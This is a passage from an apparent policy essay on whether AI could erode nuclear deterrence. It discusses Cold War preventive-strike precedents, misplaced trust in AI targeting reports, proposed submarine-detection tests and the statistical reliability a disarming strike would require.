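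Similar fears arose early in the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, even though its advantages over both countries were far more certain than any an untested AI system would give it. This restraint is somewhat reassuring, but a leader who expected to permanently lose the power to retaliate might be less patient.

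The opposite mistake is to believe that one's own disarming strike will work. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported, with complete certainty, the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. A sensible president would doubt the report, but one who already expected a Chinese attack might believe it.

Preparing for an attack can be dangerous even if none comes. Mobile launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and submarines that use their radios less are harder to call back. According to Fakti.bg's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, governments that fear AI attacks on their command systems may want fewer steps between a warning and a counterattack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that beliefs about technological progress can affect the risks countries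 take when they add AI to nuclear systems. Boasts about a future decisive weapon could therefore do harm long before it existed.

### What would settle the matter

Navies could answer part of the question by hunting their own submarines. For several months, one team would use every available sensor while crews tried to evade detection with decoys, noise and changes of depth. The case that submarines would survive a first strike would be much weaker if the team tracked every one continuously, but a disarming strike would still be risky if it lost even one for a few hours. Armies could run the same exercise with mobile launchers, and missile-defense tests could use large salvos with decoys that the interceptor's designers had never seen.

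Researchers could test whether finding submarines requires general AI by giving the same archived sensor data to a general AI system and to human experts with specialized software. If both found the same submarines, the analysis would not require general AI. The case for needing general AI would be much stronger if neither found any, but the general system then designed a new sensor that could find them and human physicists with specialized tools could not design one as good.

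No realistic program of tests could establish the reliability that an attacker needs. To be 95 percent confident of a success rate of at least 0.9995 per target, the attacker would need about 6,000 consecutive successes under conditions that matched a real war. Outsiders may not hear about the simpler tests, because a navy that discovered its submarines were visible would want to keep the result secret while it fixed the problem, and outsiders would have to infer the discovery from what the navy bought next.
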